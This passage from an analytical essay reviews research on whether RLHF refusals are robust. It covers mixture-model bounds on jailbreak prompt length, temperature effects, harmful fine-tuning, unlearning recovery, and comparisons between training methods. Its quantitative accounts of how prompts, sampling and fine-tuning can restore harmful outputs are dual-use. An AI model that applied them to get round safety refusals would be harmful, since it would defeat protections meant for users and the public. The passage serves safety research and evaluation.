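Hosts also control the fine-tuning they offer customers, where they can use a training loss that Qi and colleagues designed to protect refusals. It limits how far predictions for the first five tokens can move from the original model's. When a token has become ten times as probable as in the original model, the training signal to raise its probability further falls to 2% of its normal strength at positions 2 to 5, but only to 89% at later positions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with this loss, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 4.6%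 of requests, compared with 88.9% after standard fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on conversation summaries, the rate was 3.2% with this loss and 23.4% without it, and the model learned to summarise almost as well as with standard fine-tuning.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can turn off all of these controls. Only the protection trained into the weights remains, and fine-tuning can weaken it. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. Zhou and colleagues report that theirs held up much better, giving harmful answers to only 1.8% of requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, but a determined person could train on many more.

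Most people who raise the temperature of an open model are not trying to get harmful answers. A developer building a story-writing service, for example, may want the variety of T = 2 without weakening the model's refusals. A gate in the inference software would help that developer, even though anyone could switch it off.

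## What suppressed but possible outputs imply for RLHF

Gates and classifiers limit which answers reach a user, but the harmful answers stay in the model's output distribution. This has led some researchers to argue that RLHF can't make a model robust. The argument has four steps:

1. RLHF changes the probabilities of a model's outputs without reducing any of them to zero.
2. Harmful answers that the model could give before RLHF therefore keep some probability.
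3. A change of conditions, such as a higher temperature or a different prompt, can raise that probability.
4. RLHF is therefore not robust.

### What the proofs add to the first two steps

The first two steps hold for the RLHF optimum, which multiplies each answer's probability in the reference model by a positive factor. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, attribute this to the KL penalty, which keeps every harmful answer that the reference model can give possible. They also note that the probability of such an answer may already be close to zero.

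Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call training support-preserving if

P_before(y | x) > 0 implies P_after(y | x) > 0

for every prompt x and answer y. Their first theorem assumes that training multiplies the probability of each harmful answer by a number above zero, and concludes that harmful answers remain possible. This is correct, but the conclusion is almost the same as the assumption.

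They also claim that a filter with a limited budget can't reduce the rate of harmful answers to zero. Taken literally, this is false, because a filter could ignore the model and always refuse. If the filter must pick one of q answers from the model, some risk remains, because all q could be harmful. But if a share p of the model's answers is harmful, the chance that all q are harmful is only p^q. With p at 1% and q at 16, a filter that recognised harm perfectly would fail once in 10³² prompts.

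In Dutt and colleagues' experiments, the rate of harmful answers levelled off far above this. For Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, it was 24% with a budget of one query, 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. Rare, suppressed answers can't explain a rate of 9% at that budget. Either the filter, which scored answers by keywords, often picked the wrong one, or the model nearly always complied with some of the prompts. A keyword rule also decided which answers counted as harmful, and Dutt and colleagues accept that their figures are not definitive lower bounds. They give only proof sketches for their remaining theorems. One of these theorems constructs models in which harm depends on a cryptographically hidden feature, which shows that such models could exist but not that real ones resemble them.

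*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) asserts that RLHF only redistributes the use of abilities a model already has. The paper takes this claim from studies of reasoning and doesn't prove it for safety. In its experiment, combining known attack techniques raised the success rate against GPT-OSS-20B from 14.3% to 71.4%. These percentages match one and five of the seven request categories in the test, so the difference rests on very few cases. The experiment also had no comparison model with different training, so it can't show that RLHF was the cause.

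### How a prompt can bring a behaviour back

The third step has a more substantial theory behind it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's distribution over text as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. The components might correspond to different sources of training text. A prompt s changes their weights by Bayes' rule:

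odds of P₋ after s = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

Text that P₋ is much more likely to produce than P₊ therefore shifts weight towards P₋. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two components always differ by a KL divergence of at least β per sentence. On average, each sentence drawn from P₋ then multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by roughly e^β or more.

To state the theorem, they give each sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). They assume that the expected score of P₋ never rises above some negative number γ. For any small ε, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

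(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The prompt length needed to elicit bad behaviour depends only on the logarithm of α, so making that behaviour rarer gives little protection. With β at 5, cutting α by a factor of a million adds fewer than three sentences to the required prompt. Sampling n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only log(n)/β sentences. In a conversation, however, the model's own refusals become part of the text and shift weight back towards P₊, so the user has to supply more text.

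For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With ε at 0.1, the prompt would need to be about one to seven sentences long. In a test on Llama 2 13B Chat, the length needed was close to the predicted three sentences. They tested traits such as agreeableness and anti-immigration views, which a model can show in a single sentence without any expertise.

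Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in its pretrained version. This led them to conjecture, without settling the question, that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer (lower α) but also easier to single out with a prompt (higher β). For example, if RLHF cut α from one in 100 to one in 10 billion and raised β from 4 to 20, the number of sentences needed to make the two components about equally likely, log(1/α)/β, would stay at 1.15.

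According to the paper's summary, within its framework a prompt can elicit any behaviour that has a finite probability. This result depends heavily on the framework's assumptions, because a nonzero probability isn't enough. Imagine a model in which each sentence has a 1% chance of being bad, whatever came before it. Bad behaviour is possible, but no prompt can make it more likely. This model also has no ill-behaved component, because a component that produced only bad sentences could have a weight of at most 0.01ⁿ in texts of n sentences, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

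The theorem therefore holds only if bad behaviour persists, so that one bad sentence makes another much more likely. This is somewhat plausible, because language models tend to continue as they have begun. But P₋ must also stay bad after every possible prompt, and real models may have no component that consistent. Wolf and colleagues couldn't isolate the components of a real model, so their measurements use a version of the model fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, while dangerous instructions must be correct across many sentences.

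Su and colleagues prove a similar result without a mixture. They assume that harmful answers survive training and that an adversary can move the output distribution a certain distance towards them. The adversary's chance of success is then at least

1 − γₛ · (1 − Φ)

where Φ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the adversary's strength, and γₛ rises as training concentrates models in the region that the adversary can't reach. With Φ at 0.99, the guaranteed chance is 90% if γₛ is 10 and zero if γₛ is 100. The theorem therefore says nothing about a sufficiently safe model, despite being titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable".

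Raising the temperature has a much weaker effect than the prompts in these theorems. If the choice between P₋ and P₊ is treated as a single draw, with odds of 100 million to one against P₋, then setting T = 2 reduces those odds to 10,000 to one, and no temperature can make P₋ the more likely component. With β at 5, four sentences typical of P₋ multiply the odds in its favor by e²⁰, or about 485 million, which makes P₋ almost five times as likely as P₊. A model could therefore be safe at any usable temperature and still fail against a short prompt.

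### The softmax objection

The first two steps of the argument apply to any model with a softmax output, whether or not it was trained with RLHF. A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible text has some probability, even in a model that never learned anything harmful. A model that chose evenly among 100,000 tokens would write a particular 300-token set of harmful instructions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰. If a nonzero probability of harmful text were enough to make a model unsafe, this model would be unsafe too.

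The same is true of real models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering dangerous biology out of their training data. The strongest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The resulting model still gives every text some probability, including text from the removed documents. Truncation, by contrast, can cut a suppressed answer's probability to exactly zero without changing what the model has learned.

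An invented example shows what the argument leaves out. One model knows how to do something harmful but has learned to refuse, while another never learned how and has had no refusal training. A useful answer needs 20 specific details, and the second model can only guess each one from ten equally likely options.

| | Trained to refuse | Never learned the details |
|---|---|---|
| Complying opening, T = 1 | 0.1% | 80% |
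| Useful answer after that opening, T = 1 | 90% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Useful harmful answer overall, T = 1 | 0.09% | 8 in 10²¹ |
| Useful harmful answer overall, T = 2 | 2.3% | 7 in 10²¹ |

Flattening makes a useful harmful answer 25 times as likely in the first model. It makes one slightly less likely in the second, because options that are already equally likely stay equally likely. Counting refusals would rank the models in the wrong order, since the second model usually starts to comply.

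A better second step would be that harmful answers are likely enough to appear in practice, and competent when they do. That has to be measured for each model. In the repeated-sampling experiments described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B failed on about four times as many requests as Olmo-3-7B. Both models give every harmful answer some probability, so that can't explain the difference. The experiments are also stronger evidence that harmful answers occur than that they are usable.

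### An uncertain boundary or a hidden component

Decision flips, in which a model refuses a request in some samples and complies in others, are most common on ambiguous requests, such as those for copyrighted text. If the training examples don't settle such a case, refusing and complying will end up with similar probabilities, and sampling will produce both. This is a simpler explanation for most flips than treating the compliant answer as a sample from P₋. The problem is then an unclear rule, and more examples of such cases might fix it.

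These explanations make different predictions. In the mixture that Wolf and colleagues describe, a harmful answer is a sign that P₋ is producing the text, so bad behaviour should become more likely on unrelated subjects later in the same conversation. If the boundary is only uncertain, a model that recites some song lyrics would be no more likely to help with a burglary afterwards. The sampling experiments can't distinguish the two explanations, because they start a new conversation for every answer.

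An uncertain boundary can't explain every failure, because a model that refuses a clearly harmful request 9,999 times out of 10,000 is not close to the boundary. Shallow refusal training would be enough to produce such failures, so a hidden component isn't necessary to explain them.

### Robust against what?

The fourth step doesn't specify what RLHF fails to be robust against. The experiments in this field test three separate things.

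| Test | What changes | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Which tokens the software draws, and how flat their distribution is | This request can get a harmful answer |
| Adversarial prompts | The input | Some input can get a harmful answer |
| Further fine-tuning | The model's weights | A little training can restore the behaviour |

If a model sometimes gives a harmful answer under random sampling, an adversary can get one by repeating the request. But a model can refuse every time under random sampling and still fail against an adversary who rewrites the prompt. A million refusals of a plain request give a good estimate of the risk from that request, but little evidence about the worst prompt someone might write.

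Sampling reveals even less about how a model will respond to fine-tuning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this with small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to match the English model's output probabilities until the KL divergence between them was close to zero. Flattening would affect the two models in nearly the same way. But when they fine-tuned both on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. They found the same result with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

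A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, relearned about as slowly as the English model. The cause of the fast relearning must therefore be in the weights, where a test of output probabilities can't detect it. These models lost knowledge, whereas refusal training leaves most knowledge in place, so fine-tuning can recover even more from a refusal-trained model.

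Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared adversarial prompts with fine-tuning and other changes to a model's internals. In 64 of 65 versions of Llama-3-8B trained to forget dangerous biology, fine-tuning restored at least as much knowledge as the most successful adversarial prompt. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of how much knowledge new prompts might restore.

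It can also greatly overstate the risk from prompts. The version with the best balance of forgetting and general ability got 26% of the biology questions right before any attack, 28% after the best prompt attack and 66% after the best change to its internals. This model might be good enough for a company that keeps its weights private, but not for anyone who publishes them.

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine chat models, eight of which had been through refusal training. Fine-tuning again tended to succeed more often than adversarial prompts. The two success rates had no clear correlation, but nine models are too few to rule one out.

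None of these experiments varied the temperature. The best evidence linking sampling to the other tests comes from Qi and colleagues, who trained a model on recovery examples. The training made the model more resistant to both varied decoding and adversarial prompts, which suggests that these weaknesses share a cause, but the model remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

### Is RLHF to blame?

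Blaming RLHF in particular requires showing that other training methods do better. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. STAR-1, R2D-R1 and SafeChain are safety training datasets. Higher scores are safer in both tests.

| Training | AttaQ safety score | AIR-Bench refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.37 | 26% |
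| Supervised, SafeChain | 0.37 | 25% |
| Supervised, R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 41% |
| Preference training, R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 41% |
| Supervised, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 66% |

With the same source of prompts, changing the training method changed scores by at most 0.03 on AttaQ and 7 points on AIR-Bench. Changing the data for supervised training changed them by 0.39 and 34 points. Reinforcement learning scored slightly better, although one would expect it to score worse if it were the source of the weakness. However, its reward came from a separate model, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the method.

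Jia and colleagues also measured entropy, which is low when one next token has most of the probability. They measured it at words such as "wait" and "but" in reasoning about unsafe prompts, where a chain of thought might change course. Average entropy was 0.24 in the original model, 0.12 after supervised training and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. A sharper distribution takes a higher temperature to flatten, so this is a small hint that reinforcement learning might make refusals more stable at high temperatures. However, they measured all three models on text written by the original model, and they didn't test higher temperatures.

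Preference training can be effective against adversarial prompts, but the effect can fade with further fine-tuning. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) applied DPO to three chat models and then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions. The table shows the average success rate of two styles of attack.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| First attack, original models | 41.1% | 73.5% |
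| First attack, with DPO | 2.7% | 43.6% |
| Second attack, original models | 28.8% | 39.4% |
| Second attack, with DPO | 1.7% | 14.9% |

Despite the rise from 2.7% to 43.6%, DPO kept most of its advantage over the original models, which also became much less safe. The gap shrank from 38 to 30 percentage points on the first attack and from 27 to 24.5 on the second. The best of three methods that steer a model's activations instead of training its outputs also became less effective, going from 30.8% to 60.2% on the first attack. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to weaken several kinds of safety measures.

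Some evidence points to a weakness in preference methods themselves. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) analysed the gradient of the DPO loss and concluded that the loss is poorly suited to learning refusals. Their alternative trains the model to refuse even after it has begun an unsafe answer, and separately to unlearn harmful knowledge.

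Su and colleagues modified DPO so that, when a prompt is harmful, the reference model gets an extra instruction to answer responsibly. The KL penalty then holds the trained model close to a safer distribution. They tested plain requests and ten kinds of attack from HarmBench, all with greedy decoding. The average attack success rate was 44.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 42.0% after ordinary DPO and 37.0% after the modified version. The choice of reference therefore matters somewhat, as their criticism of the KL penalty would suggest. But the modified model still gives every harmful answer a nonzero probability, so it can't have become safer by eliminating those answers.

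Staying close to the starting model can be an advantage. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) cites findings that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised training does, and that the model forgets less as a result. It also shows that supervised training can generalise as well as reinforcement learning when the data is suitable. Much of this research concerns tasks such as mathematics, so the results may not carry over to refusals.

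The content of the training examples seems to matter whichever method uses them. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025), models trained with supervised safety training, DPO or a combination of the two all became more resistant to attacks as the number of attack examples in training grew. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, found that supervised training on refusals with step-by-step reasons worked better than standard supervised training. Content also seems to matter in training on recovery examples.

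The most likely cause is therefore refusal training on a narrow set of examples, which RLHF shares with the alternatives. For temperature, this is still an inference from other kinds of tests. To compare the methods directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same prompts by supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF, match their refusal rates at T = 1, and then measure how many refusals each copy loses at T = 2.
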